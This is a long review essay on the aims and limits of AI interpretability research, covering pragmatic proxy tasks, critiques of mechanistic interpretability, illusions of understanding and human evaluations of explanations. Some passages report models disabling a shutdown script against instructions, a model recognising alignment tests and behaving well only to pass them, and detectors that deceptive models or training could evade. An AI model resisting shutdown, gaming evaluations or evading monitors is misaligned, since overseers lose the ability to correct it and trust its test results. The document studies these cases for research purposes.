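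This is a research proposal with hypothetical examples, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it would be hard to test. In a dialogue, each person's replies shape the explanation that follows, so researchers can't show the same explanation to a hundred people and compare the results, as they could in an ordinary study. Kim and colleagues call this having a human "entangled" in the loop. It makes experiments hard to reproduce, and hard to control because changing one thing changes the whole conversation. People also differ in background and in how they like to learn, and models can respond quite differently to small changes of wording. Language models could stand in for human students during development, which would be cheap and fast, but Kim and colleagues recognise that the final goal is to teach real people.

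Nobody can observe a person's understanding of a model directly, so Kim and colleagues suggest measuring what the person can do with that understanding. After talking with a model about its criteria for a good answer, a person should be able to predict how it will rate answers they did not discuss. Similarly, a person who has been taught a superhuman chess concept should be able to say whether it applies in a new position. When researchers cannot look up the true answer, they can measure results instead, such as whether the player's chess rating improves. When the aim is to improve the model, they can check whether the person changed its behaviour as intended, although Kim and colleagues concede that methods without interpretability might have worked just as well.

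These tests would reveal when a student had enjoyed a lesson without learning anything, but not necessarily when a model had taught the wrong thing. Kim and colleagues note that models often can't explain why they behave as they do, much as native speakers follow rules of grammar that they can't state. They hope the person and the model can work it out together by trying hypothetical cases. The chess study had an advantage here because it drew its lessons from AlphaZero's activations and search rather than from the program's description of itself.

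A model might also mislead its student deliberately. Kim and colleagues accept that a conversation may leave out important behaviour, and they recommend inspective methods for high-stakes safety work, where a model could be deceptive. They also suggest combining the two approaches in what they call open-model surgery. Researchers would question a model while disabling or amplifying parts of it, somewhat as neurosurgeons talk to awake patients during brain surgery. A deceptive model would then have to keep its answers consistent with changes that the researchers could see inside it. The researchers would need to know enough about those parts to notice an inconsistency, and that knowledge would have to come from inspecting the network's internals.

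## The view that useful results matter more than understanding

Finding out what a network's parts do is laborious, and some researchers have concluded that people should judge this work by what it lets them do, even if nobody ends up understanding the network. The most prominent of them is Neel Nanda, who led the analysis of clock addition and later the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In 2025 he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead. That December his team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which explains why they stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks.

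### Why the team changed course

The team mainly wants the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) to go well. They want their research to be useful within about ten years, and they particularly value work that would help if such systems arrive in two to five. Complete reverse-engineering looked too far off for that. Sparse autoencoders always leave part of each activation unexplained, and that part isn't just noise, because enlarging the autoencoder's dictionary captures concepts from it. When a researcher disables one part of a network, other parts compensate, which makes the experiment harder to interpret. Current models also reason at length, use tools and act over many steps, which makes the procedure to be explained much more complicated.

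The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and they now think they measured the wrong thing. They tracked how accurately an autoencoder of a given sparsity reconstructed a model's activations. The scores improved, but nobody could say how much an improvement mattered. They learned more by trying to use the autoencoders. They had predicted, for example, that a classifier built from a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe would, but it mostly didn't. The autoencoders were better at finding things nobody had been looking for, such as features that respond to whether a model has learned any facts about a person or place. The team decided that this was useful but didn't justify the effort the field was putting in.

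### Proxy tasks and the place of curiosity

The team uses what it calls proxy tasks instead of reconstruction scores. A proxy task is an objective test on today's models that stands in for a goal about future ones. If the goal is to find hidden aims in powerful future systems, the proxy might be a game in which one group trains a hidden aim into a model and another group tries to discover it without knowing what it is. A proxy is good only if success would make people believe they had got closer to the real goal.

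Many of these tasks are tests of understanding. The Google DeepMind team accepts any falsifiable prediction that follows from a hypothesis about a model, as long as the prediction isn't purely about interpretability's own concepts. One hypothesis was that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests. This predicts that the model will comply once someone removes the direction, which anyone can check by observing its behaviour. The team's standard is very close to defining understanding as the ability to predict and change what a network does. The team still seeks understanding, but it no longer aims for complete understanding or relies on understanding that nobody has tested.

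The team does rank understanding below method in one respect. Future models will differ from current ones in many ways, so the team expects most insights about a current model to matter mainly as evidence that a technique works. It says its finding about familiar people and places was more valuable for showing what dictionaries can discover than for what it revealed about models making up facts.

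The team also recommends trying the simplest method first, even if it doesn't involve looking inside the network. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through a list of maths problems when it was warned that it would be shut down before it finished. It could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes did so even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was treating the instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown as conflicting, and sometimes putting the problems first. When the researchers added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model complied every time. They had gained enough understanding to explain the behaviour and change it without studying the network's internals. But the explanation has limits, since the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally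 resisted shutdown even with the added instruction.

The DeepMind team's programme still includes research driven by curiosity, but with a time limit. Researchers choose a setting that resembles future systems in important ways, explore it freely for a fixed period (the team aims for two weeks), and then look for a task that would confirm what they think they have found. If they can't find one, they should move on. The team contrasts this with Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, which explores without a set task and leaves objective tests mostly until the end. One project Lindsey supervised began with the question "What is the Assistant?" and took a month or two to find anything solid. The DeepMind researchers concede that the project might have found nothing if its members had needed a proxy task from the start.

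A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, so a field that demands such predictions may steer people away from its most important discoveries. The team replies that this might be true and that some researchers should work without such predictions, but that too many already do because they enjoy it. There is little evidence that too many do. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that 30 to 60 people were working full-time on the pragmatic agenda, and the team finds it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded.

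### From "no complete account" to "no useful account"

Some months earlier, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott had gone further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay for the magazine AI Frontiers. They argue from four main premises that mechanistic interpretability rests on a mistake about what kind of thing a neural network is.

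1. A large network is a complex system, like the weather or a brain. Its behaviour arises from huge numbers of weak interactions, so studying the parts one at a time reveals little.
2. Its abilities depend on a file of weights that takes up terabytes. If a paragraph could capture what the network does, engineers could probably have built a much smaller one.
3. People can only use an explanation that is short enough to work with, ideally one that fits in short-term memory.
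4. A short explanation leaves out unusual cases, which is often where the risks are.

They conclude that the field should get fewer resources, and that people planning for AI safety should assume it will fail.

The first premise is reasonable for large models. Hendrycks and Hiscott support it by pointing out that models often behave much as before when researchers remove entire layers. But a network with complicated parts can still have a simple description. The clock-addition network also combines many weights in a nonlinear way, yet one formula describes its scores well. That network is tiny and its task is simple, so the example shows only that the premise doesn't hold for every network.

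The second premise shows that no paragraph could replace the model, but a paragraph could still tell people something true and useful about it. For example, the single sentence "CLIP can classify an object by the label stuck to it" lets people predict a whole class of mistakes, though it wouldn't help them rebuild CLIP. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who remarked in 2018 that if simple rules could pick out a pedestrian in an image, somebody would have solved the problem long ago. That is true of the full set of rules, but a car maker would still want to know whether its system tends to miss pedestrians who are pushing bicycles.

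How much a person can hold in mind is a separate empirical question, and people can use notes and computers or divide the work. So the limit in the third premise applies more to what one unaided person can grasp than to what a research group can use.

The fourth premise is the most serious, because someone who has learned the main pattern may stop looking for exceptions. The Google DeepMind researchers accept something like it. They think some legible structure drives the main features of a network's behaviour, but a long tail of messy rules of thumb also matters for performance. They also think nearly all of interpretability's successes have come from the legible part. They are willing to ignore the rest, or to put limits on how much it can matter. Whether that is safe depends on where dangerous behaviour comes from. A long-running scheme to deceive people seems fairly likely to involve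 structure that researchers can find, because it would have to shape many decisions in a consistent way, but a freak response to a strange prompt might not involve such structure.

Together, the premises give good reason to doubt that there is a complete account a person could grasp. They don't show that partial accounts are useless, and the comparison with weather suggests otherwise. Meteorologists don't track molecules, but they know what a cold front does and can issue a storm warning.

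Hendrycks and Hiscott would accept much of this, since they want researchers to work from the top down, as meteorologists do. They favour representation engineering, in which researchers find patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. They report using it to make models more honest, harder to attack and less knowledgeable about dangerous subjects. However, a pattern labelled "honesty" is also a very short summary of a very large network, and it can miss unusual cases. If the fourth premise rules out circuits, it should count against these patterns as well. The choice between circuits and representation engineering then depends on which works better in practice.

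Hendrycks and Hiscott describe the returns from interpretability as roughly nonexistent. Their evidence includes a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Researchers took months to find a group of components involved in one task, and the components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. This is decent evidence that the account took a lot of work and was incomplete. Some of their other evidence has less to do with mechanisms. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most, so their failures are weak evidence about attempts to reverse-engineer a network.

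### Steering a model that recognised its tests

The best-documented case of interpretability's practical use came a few months after that essay. When Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, the rate of bad behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to zero on the company's existing alignment tests, which put a model in situations where it could misbehave. The Google DeepMind team, which uses the case as its leading example, explains that the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

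Lindsey's group responded with a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations while it runs. They obtained it from a single pair of contrasting prompts. In outline, the method is

$$v = h_{\text{test}} - h_{\text{ordinary}}, \qquad h' = h - \alpha v,$$

where $h_{\text{test}}$ and $h_{\text{ordinary}}$ are the activations for a prompt that suggests an evaluation and one that doesn't, $h$ is the activation during the alignment test, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. With the direction subtracted, the model misbehaved in roughly 8 percent of cases. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the company's public report on the model, covers the experiments for two kinds of test, scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave and longer conversations with an auditor.

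People could infer from this that the score of zero was poor evidence about what the model would do when it didn't recognise a test. That is useful on its own, because a company might otherwise have felt reassured by the score.

They could not infer that the model would misbehave 8 percent of the time in ordinary use. The scenarios were contrived, the vector only partly removed the model's recognition of tests, and the experiment changed the model it was measuring. It was also unclear what the vector represented. It might have included something related to misbehaviour, so that subtracting it caused the bad actions rather than revealing them. The DeepMind researchers raise this possibility but doubt that it happened. They also ask whether the model was recognising fictional scenarios in general rather than tests. Subtracting unrelated directions of the same strength would show whether any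 disturbance of that size has the same effect, but it wouldn't settle either doubt, because an unrelated direction contains nothing about misbehaviour or fiction.

Several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test, yet didn't make it any more likely to resort to blackmail, one of the behaviours the tests look for. So a model that doesn't mention being tested may still have noticed. The researchers have to choose a vector by how well it suppresses test recognition. Choosing the one that produces the most blackmail would make the experiment circular, because the rate of misbehaviour is what the experiment is meant to measure.

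Anthropic has since made this kind of analysis a regular part of its assessments. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview has sections on measuring and suppressing the model's unspoken recognition that it is being tested. The blog Astral Codex Ten reports that a probe found such recognition between 8 and 17 percent of the time. It adds that the true figure could be higher, because researchers build the probe from the contexts they happen to think of, and a model may represent the same idea differently in other contexts. A probe also only reads activations, so Anthropic needed the suppression experiments too. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 also recognised tests at significant rates and did not always say so.

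The researchers who steered Sonnet 4.5 had, in the DeepMind team's words, a "highly incomplete understanding" of what was going on inside it. But they could predict that subtracting the direction would change the test scores, and they gained a much better idea of how far to trust the tests.

### Insights that change a decision

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, define interpretability work as actionable if it produces insights about an AI model that guide actions towards some goal outside interpretability. An insight can be a finding about how the model processes its inputs, an explanation of a mechanism, or a method that clarifies the model's behaviour. An action is a decision that a person would not have made without the insight.

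They grade work on two scales, concreteness and validation. A paper that says its findings "could inform safety research" scores low on both, because it neither specifies an action nor tests one. They rate Anthropic's audit and the AlphaZero chess lessons high on both. They also give an example that counts against the claim of nonexistent returns. Knowledge of the attention heads that continue repeated sequences directly influenced the design of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. But they also want researchers to compare their methods with ordinary ones, and on the AxBench benchmark, prompting and further training often beat interpretability methods at controlling language models.

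This definition requires that an insight made a difference to a person's decision, which substitution does not require. When software blocks every request that scores above a threshold, nobody decides whether to block the individual request. The earlier decision to install the software may qualify, if someone made it because of something they learned about the model.

Orgad and colleagues' definition excludes cases where nobody learns anything, but it includes some where people learn very little. Suppose a manager installs a detector because it did well on a benchmark. She knows the detector's record, but it is debatable whether she has an insight about the model. Orgad and colleagues count methods that clarify behaviour as insights, so a lenient reader could say that she does. Even a clear insight may be enough for one decision without helping anyone predict what the model will do in a new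 situation.

The standard is also stricter than it looks, because someone has to show that people would have decided differently without the insight. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment plausibly changed how Anthropic read the model's test scores, but it is much harder to know whether it affected the decision to release the model. An insight that only confirms what people already planned to do doesn't count, even if it greatly improves their understanding. Orgad and colleagues still see some value in such work, and they discuss the researcher David Bau's defence of curiosity, which is that nobody yet knows which techniques will turn out to be useful. They want the field to track usefulness as one standard, without requiring every project to meet it immediately.

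### When a detector fails without warning

The main objection to judging interpretability by results is that a detector nobody understands gives no warning of when it will fail. Its operator sees a low score both when all is well and when the detector has stopped working. The Google DeepMind team itself gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". Such a detector could do very well on a benchmark and still miss a model that deceives people strategically. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a 2026 review that broadly supports the pragmatic approach, sees this as the approach's central risk, because the harder researchers optimise for a proxy, the further it is likely to drift from the real goal. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, which is more hostile, argues that a field can't measure itself by both understanding and results,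 because results will displace understanding.

Training can make the problem worse. Astral Codex Ten explains that if developers penalise a model whenever a probe detects a concept, and the concept helps the model earn reward, training may move the concept to a different direction. The probe then stops detecting the concept even though the model still uses it. Developers might notice this if they knew how the model represented the concept, but they could not tell from the probe's score alone.

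The pragmatists' first answer is that researchers should deliberately look for ways a proxy could stop matching what they care about, test it on different kinds of data, and replace it when it fails. They also doubt that looking inside a network is inherently more rigorous than observing it from outside, since both can mislead. Their experience with sparse autoencoders supports this doubt, because classifiers built from readable features were expected to work better on unfamiliar data and mostly didn't. People can also sometimes understand a detector without understanding the network, as the engineers who built the Gemini probes did.

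These are good answers for failures that researchers can stage in advance, but weaker ones for future models that work differently, such as a model that reasons in lists of numbers instead of words. The team considers detecting deception in such models extremely important, but thinks researchers know too little about what they will look like to study the problem productively yet. It usually recommends waiting in cases like this. Waiting is sensible if there will be time between the arrival of such a model and people's reliance on it, but nobody can promise that. The objection therefore gives people a reason to rely on a detector only in conditions like those they have tested, and to want someone to study why it works. It doesn't show that they must understand a network before they use a detector on it.

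A broader worry would remain even if every detector were reliable. In a 2026 editorial in *Science*, the computer scientists Eric Horvitz and Robert West argue that the period in which people can keep AI intelligible may be closing. Pettersen (2026), in *When the Creation Becomes Opaque*, quotes their warning that people may come to depend on systems they can "neither adequately understand nor effectively guide". Horvitz and West worry that AI systems may learn what people want, and the fears and need to belong that lie behind it, while people find the systems increasingly hard to follow. A system built to win approval could then gradually wear down its users' curiosity and scepticism without making a mistake that a detector would catch.

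The Google DeepMind team sees no need for near-complete reverse-engineering to make AI go well, which implies that people can guide a system without understanding most of it. Lindsey's group, for example, changed Sonnet 4.5's behaviour using one direction and a rough idea of what that direction meant. This is a fair answer to the part of the warning about guidance, at least for current models, but less of an answer to the part about people in general. The five members of Lindsey's group could run the experiment because they worked for Anthropic, which owned the model. Anyone outside the company had to rely on what it published.

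Pettersen suggests that a system should count as intelligible in practice if people can find out what its designers optimised it for, how uncertain its answers are, what it can't know, and who is responsible when it causes harm. This standard wouldn't require everyone to understand the internals. Interpretability research could help with some of those questions, particularly uncertainty. But a developer's proxy tasks will answer such questions only if the developer decides to include them, and no probe can determine who is responsible.

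## The view that interpretability creates a false sense of understanding

Some critics of interpretability research worry that a labelled feature or a tidy diagram can make researchers feel they understand a network when they couldn't predict, explain or change what it does. That feeling can then stop them from looking further. These critics worry less about an operator who blocks every request a probe flags, because he usually knows he couldn't explain the score.

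### Why people overrate what they know

Ylikoski (2009) explains in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* that the feeling of understanding is useful even though it is unreliable. Nobody has time to understand anything completely, so people need a signal that they know enough to stop. If the feeling comes too early, they stop before they know enough.

The best-known evidence that the sense of understanding often comes too early is a set of experiments that the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002. Ylikoski and *Understanding, fast and shallow* both describe the procedure.

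1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers.
3. They wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them, then rated their original understanding again.
4. They answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and rated themselves again.
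5. They read an expert's explanation and gave a final rating.

The ratings fell sharply, and many participants were shocked by how little they knew. According to Keil (2003), people seem to believe that their knowledge of a helicopter resembles a detailed annotated drawing, when it is much coarser. They judge their knowledge of facts, film plots and procedures such as cooking pasta more accurately, so general overconfidence can't be the whole explanation. People are particularly bad at judging how well they know mechanisms, which many interpretability researchers study.

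Some of the drop, though, may come from a general loss of confidence rather than from discovering a gap in one particular explanation. Meyers and colleagues (2023) found in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion.

Ylikoski summarises several causes that Keil suggested. When people can see an object's parts, they may mistake what they could work out by looking at it for what they already know. They also confuse levels, so someone who grasps that brakes slow a car may feel they also understand the brake lines and pads. And people rarely have to explain how things work, so they get little practice at noticing when they can't.

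A circuit diagram shows a network's parts, so a researcher who can trace its arrows may believe she could reproduce the mechanism without the diagram. A label such as "France" encourages the confusion of levels because it describes what a feature responds to, but not how the network computes or uses it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people often replace a hard question about mechanism with an easier one about function. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works probably wants to know which button to press. Ylikoski adds that finding a category for a puzzling observation restores people's confidence, and that they may mistake this confidence for insight. Naming a neuron could give researchers the same false sense of insight.

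### One laboratory with one tool

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Nature, 2024), Messeri and Crockett make a related argument about scientists who use AI. Scientists hope that AI will digest the literature, stand in for human research subjects, analyse enormous datasets and review papers. Messeri and Crockett don't object to all such uses, but they worry that scientists who trust a tool to overcome their own limits will come to believe they understand more than they do. More accurate AI wouldn't solve this, because the error is in how scientists judge their own understanding.

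In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) instead fears that AI will produce theories that predict well but that nobody can follow. He compares them to a chess engine's moves, which people trust because the engine wins. A grandmaster who trusts such a move at least knows that he doesn't understand it.

Messeri and Crockett name three illusions in an article about science in general. The illusions are easy to apply to an imaginary laboratory that studies every network with the same sparse autoencoder and has the same AI model label the features.

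One form of false understanding is the illusion of explanatory depth, which Rozenblit and Keil measured. Messeri and Crockett imagine a scientist whose AI model predicts something with 97 percent accuracy and who mistakes this for understanding why it happens. Staff at the imaginary laboratory might similarly see accurate reconstructions and readable labels and conclude that they know how a network reaches its answers. But *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a sparse autoencoder mainly captures what a network represents at one point, and not necessarily what later layers do with it, so the staff would still not know how the network uses those representations to produce an answer.

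In the illusion of exploratory breadth, scientists believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit their tools. For example, when online studies became popular in social science, questionnaires became more common than measurements of behaviour because they are easier to put online. The laboratory's tool describes each activation as a sum of a few directions, so its staff are more likely to ask which directions are active than whether the network arranges numbers in a circle. The researchers who searched the clock-multiplication networks for the wrong waves had a similar problem, but they could tell from their messy results that something was missing.

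The illusion of objectivity is the belief that a tool has no point of view, or can represent every point of view, when it reflects its training data and its makers' choices. The labels depend on the texts, dictionary size and penalty that somebody chose, but they may seem like readings from an instrument because everyone in the laboratory sees the same ones. Messeri and Crockett point out that such choices become hard to see once a tool is in use, especially for people who didn't build it.

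They compare a science that relies on one approach to a field planted with a single crop, which is efficient but vulnerable to disease. They recommend teams whose members differ in background and in how they approach problems. The laboratory might also want a rival that uses a different method, since researchers needed a second method to find the error in the standard account of clock addition.

### Appealing pictures and missing hypotheses

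Interpretability researchers had already made a similar criticism of their own field. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that researchers relied too heavily on intuitions from striking examples, which sometimes led to illusory progress. A vivid picture can make people feel strongly that they understand something, whether or not the picture is accurate.

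They illustrate the danger with the bell curve. In one dimension, most values lie near the centre. In higher dimensions, a typical point's distance from the centre grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. With 768 dimensions and a standard deviation of 1 in each, nearly every point lies in a thin shell between 25 and 30 units from the centre. Someone reasoning from the one-dimensional case would wrongly expect most points to be near the centre.

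Studying a neuron through the input that excites it most can be misleading. Leavitt and Morcos take an example from the researcher Ferenc Huszár, in which a neuron responds to images of random static. The pixels in such images vary around a middle grey, so the most probable image is a plain grey square, even though real static almost never looks like that. A program that searches for the neuron's ideal input may therefore return a grey square, and a researcher could conclude that the neuron detects blank images.

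Knowing what activates a neuron, even accurately, doesn't show that the neuron matters to the network's performance. In 2017, researchers found a neuron in a language network that seemed to track whether a text was positive or negative. Others later disabled it, and the network recognised sentiment almost as well as before. Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty that discouraged neurons from specialising in one category, and the networks performed about as well, or sometimes better. But another team found that disabling neurons tuned to linguistic features did more harm than disabling less specialised ones, so the evidence is mixed.

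Leavitt and Morcos also criticise saliency maps. Some barely change when researchers randomise the network, and the maps do little to help people predict its answers. They mainly recommend stating hypotheses that could turn out to be false. "Specialised neurons are the foundation of the network" is too vague to test. A better hypothesis is that disabling neurons that detect curves will reduce accuracy on round objects, and that disabling the most specialised ones will reduce it most. If the network relies more on patterns spread across many neurons, disabling such a pattern should reduce accuracy more than disabling any single neuron.

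They also advise researchers to be more sceptical the more intuitive a result feels. This is good advice, and some later researchers have followed it. Nanda and colleagues, for example, tested their account of clock addition by deleting the frequencies the network would need if the account were right.

### The neuron that seemed to mean three things

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce et al., 2021) gives the clearest demonstration of how a pattern can mislead. The team passed about 625,000 sentences through BERT, a language model that Google researchers released in 2018, and looked for the ones that most strongly activated particular neurons in its last layer. The sentences came from four datasets: Quora questions, passages from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels.

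The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". In the question-answering dataset, the top sentences described events and began with a date. In the novels, they described somebody taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. A researcher with only one of these datasets could have confidently given the neuron a label that was wrong for the others.

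The team then checked whether neuron 221 was unusual. Two people examined each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it contained top examples or random ones. Both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets of top examples for neurons, but in only 4 of 29 sets of random sentences. A third group of sets contained the top sentences for random directions through BERT's activations. There is no reason to expect such directions to mean anything, yet both people found a pattern in 27 of 33 sets. So a clear theme among the top examples is poor evidence that a neuron represents that theme.

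The reason lies in how the model arranges sentences. BERT turns each sentence $s$ into a list of 768 numbers, $e_s$, which gives its position in a space with 768 dimensions. The activation along a direction $v$ is

$$a_v(s) = e_s \cdot v.$$

For a single neuron, $v$ has a 1 in one place and zeros elsewhere, so the formula picks out one of the 768 numbers. Sentences on similar subjects tend to lie close together, and different datasets occupy different regions.

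| Group of sentences | Dataset | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Songs | Questions | 9 | 8 |
| Exams | Questions | 4 | 6 |
| Programming | Questions | 2 | 9 |
| Battles | Encyclopedia | 8 | −7 |
| Census figures | Encyclopedia | 3 | −9 |
| Rivers | Encyclopedia | 1 | −5 |

Someone who sorts the questions by neuron A will find songs at the top and may call it a song neuron, while someone who sorts the encyclopedia by it will call it a battle neuron. Neuron B will look like a programming neuron in one dataset and a river neuron in the other. Some group of sentences has to lie furthest along any direction a researcher chooses, and that group will probably have a theme because neighbouring sentences are alike. Random directions look meaningful for the same reason.

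The researcher sees nothing that contradicts the label, because ten sentences are only about 0.006 percent of the Quora dataset. The top examples are also often outliers. The 1 percent of Quora questions that lay furthest from the rest accounted for 48 percent of all top examples, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top example for 56 neurons. But the illusion persisted when the team removed these outliers. People's readiness to see patterns also contributed. One annotator found 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another found 40 patterns in 25 sets.

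BERT's neurons do carry some meaning, however. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five groups, from lowest to highest activation, and counted how often common words appeared in each. Within a single dataset, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23 to 30 percent of word-neuron pairs. Only 1.9 percent of pairs showed this pattern in all four datasets, but that is still far more than chance would produce. Some directions therefore track something across very different kinds of text, and researchers can look for them by examining the full range of activations.

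Many researchers now study features from sparse autoencoders rather than single neurons. These features are directions learned in training, so they may well be more meaningful than random ones, and the BERT study did not test them. But researchers still label them from the examples that activate them most strongly, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes disagreement about whether sparse autoencoders find a model's real features at all. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) is more careful and ties every mechanistic explanation to a particular behaviour and distribution of examples. By that standard, we can say only that neuron 221 responds strongly to questions about songs among questions on Quora.

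### How far the argument goes

The argument that interpretability creates a false sense of understanding starts from the premise that people are bad at judging how well they understand mechanisms. Rozenblit and Keil's experiments support this premise well for everyday devices.

The argument also depends on researchers sharing this weakness. Psychologists have found the illusion in experts as well as novices, and Ylikoski gives several reasons to expect it among scientists. Journals have detailed rules for reporting data but none for presenting explanations. Participants in the experiments could compare their answers with an expert's, whereas scientists at the frontier have no such expert to consult. They also depend on specialists in other areas whose understanding they can't check. These reasons are plausible, but Ylikoski presents them as hypotheses and found little research that tested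 them.

The view also assumes that the many diagrams and short labels interpretability produces create a feeling of understanding. *The Flatland Fallacy* argues that simple explanations of complex phenomena give psychologists a similar false confidence. Finally, the view assumes that this feeling can arise when the explanation is wrong. The BERT team experienced this themselves when their first experiments with one dataset suggested clear meanings for many neurons.

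Together, these premises establish a real risk, but they don't show how often researchers are mistaken. Measuring this would require a sample of published labels and circuits, a record of how well researchers believe they understand each one, and a test on new cases. The BERT study gives rates for one way of reading one layer of one model, and a careful researcher wouldn't rely on that method alone. The argument also doesn't show that people would be better calibrated without interpretability. Messeri and Crockett cite work suggesting that ordinary users, most of whom have never seen a circuit diagram, also overestimate how well they understand AI systems.

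### Correction by experiment

Many interpretability researchers would reply that every science starts with suggestive pictures and corrects them by experiment. Williams and colleagues describe how scientists observe a system's behaviour to form rough sketches of its mechanism, which later work can refine. Leavitt and Morcos also call intuition an indispensable first step. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, accepts that scientists' explanations may be almost as patchy as other people's, but observes that science still works, largely because scientists can rely on one another.

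In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) adds that all scientific explanations are incomplete, so incompleteness alone can't make an explanation an illusion. Scientists who treat their explanations as provisional can know they have only part of the answer. Heck recommends preregistration, in which researchers write down their predictions before they see the results. Anyone who had predicted that neuron 221 would respond to songs in every dataset would have found out they were wrong from the first list of Wikipedia sentences.

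This is a strong reply, and the BERT study supports it, because the researchers who saw the false patterns also exposed them by trying more datasets. But researchers are less likely to run another experiment when they feel strongly that they already understand the network. Most features in a dictionary of millions will never get as much scrutiny as the clock-addition networks did.

Corrections may also fail to reach people outside the field. Messeri and Crockett describe an experiment in which participants who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon reported understanding it better themselves, although they had learned nothing about how it worked. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that trust in a source can also lead people to mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one. Someone who reads that a company has mapped the concepts inside its model could easily make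 both errors, and is unlikely to see the technical paper that later revises the map.

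## Do explanations help people predict and diagnose models?

Researchers can test whether explanations give people real understanding or only the feeling of it by showing an explanation of a model to some people and not to others, then comparing how well the two groups predict what the model will do or find what is wrong with it. These studies have mostly had disappointing results. But most of their participants were ordinary users or data scientists, and most of the explanations were simpler than a circuit or a dictionary of features, so the results are only indirect evidence about interpretability research.

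### How often anyone checks

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large database for papers on explainable AI, the broad field that tries to make AI systems understandable to people. They found 18,254 papers, of which only 253 had a phrase such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback" in the title or abstract. The team read those 253, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 reported testing their method on people, or 0.7 percent of the total. The team had expected 30 or 40 percent, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where they work.

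The true share is almost certainly higher than 0.7 percent, because the search could find a human test only if the title or abstract used one of the listed phrases, and "user study" wasn't among them. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations on hundreds of people. Its abstract mentions explainable AI and describes the experiment but contains none of the listed phrases, so the search would apparently have counted the paper as untested. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would leave the share at 7 percent. But they also cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading conferences, about one in five of which evaluated a method with users. The figure for the whole field probably lies between 0.7 and 20 percent, which is still low for a field whose purpose is to explain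 things to people.

The more reliable finding is that nearly half (109) of the 237 relevant papers that did use such phrases contained no test on people. Some argued that their method was explainable by design and needed no test, and others compared their method's output with labels people had written earlier.

Many of the tests that researchers did run were weak. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Others asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or had them choose between it and an obviously bad alternative, such as one with grammatical errors. These tests measure plausibility, or how convincing an explanation seems, and people could find an explanation convincing without being able to predict anything about the model.

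### Measuring what an explanation adds

Barez and colleagues propose a better measure, people's accuracy with an explanation minus their accuracy without it. If people correctly predict a model's output 70 percent of the time after seeing an explanation, but could manage 65 percent using common sense, the explanation adds 5 points. Comparing the explanation with a simpler aid, such as a few examples of the model's behaviour, is also useful, since an elaborate method that adds no more than the examples do may not be worth the effort.

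Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's output after seeing an explanation. In forward simulation, people see a new input and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and its output, then predict what the model would do if the input were changed. Both are forms of the first test of understanding, which is predicting new cases.

These experiments are easy to get wrong. An explanation shown with the question may give away the model's answer ("the word *dreadful* counted strongly against this film"). And if a model is usually right, people who know nothing about it can predict it well by working out the right answer themselves. Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal designed their experiments in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) to avoid both problems. They showed people explanations for one set of inputs and tested them on another, and they balanced the test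 so that the model was often wrong.

Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods on two models, one that judged film reviews and one that predicted people's incomes from a table of facts about them. They found clear evidence that explanations helped people predict a model's behaviour in only two cases. LIME, which estimates how much each part of an input contributed to a decision, helped people predict the income model. A method that compares an input with similar known cases helped with counterfactual simulation, which means predicting a model's output after its input is changed. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones would help them.

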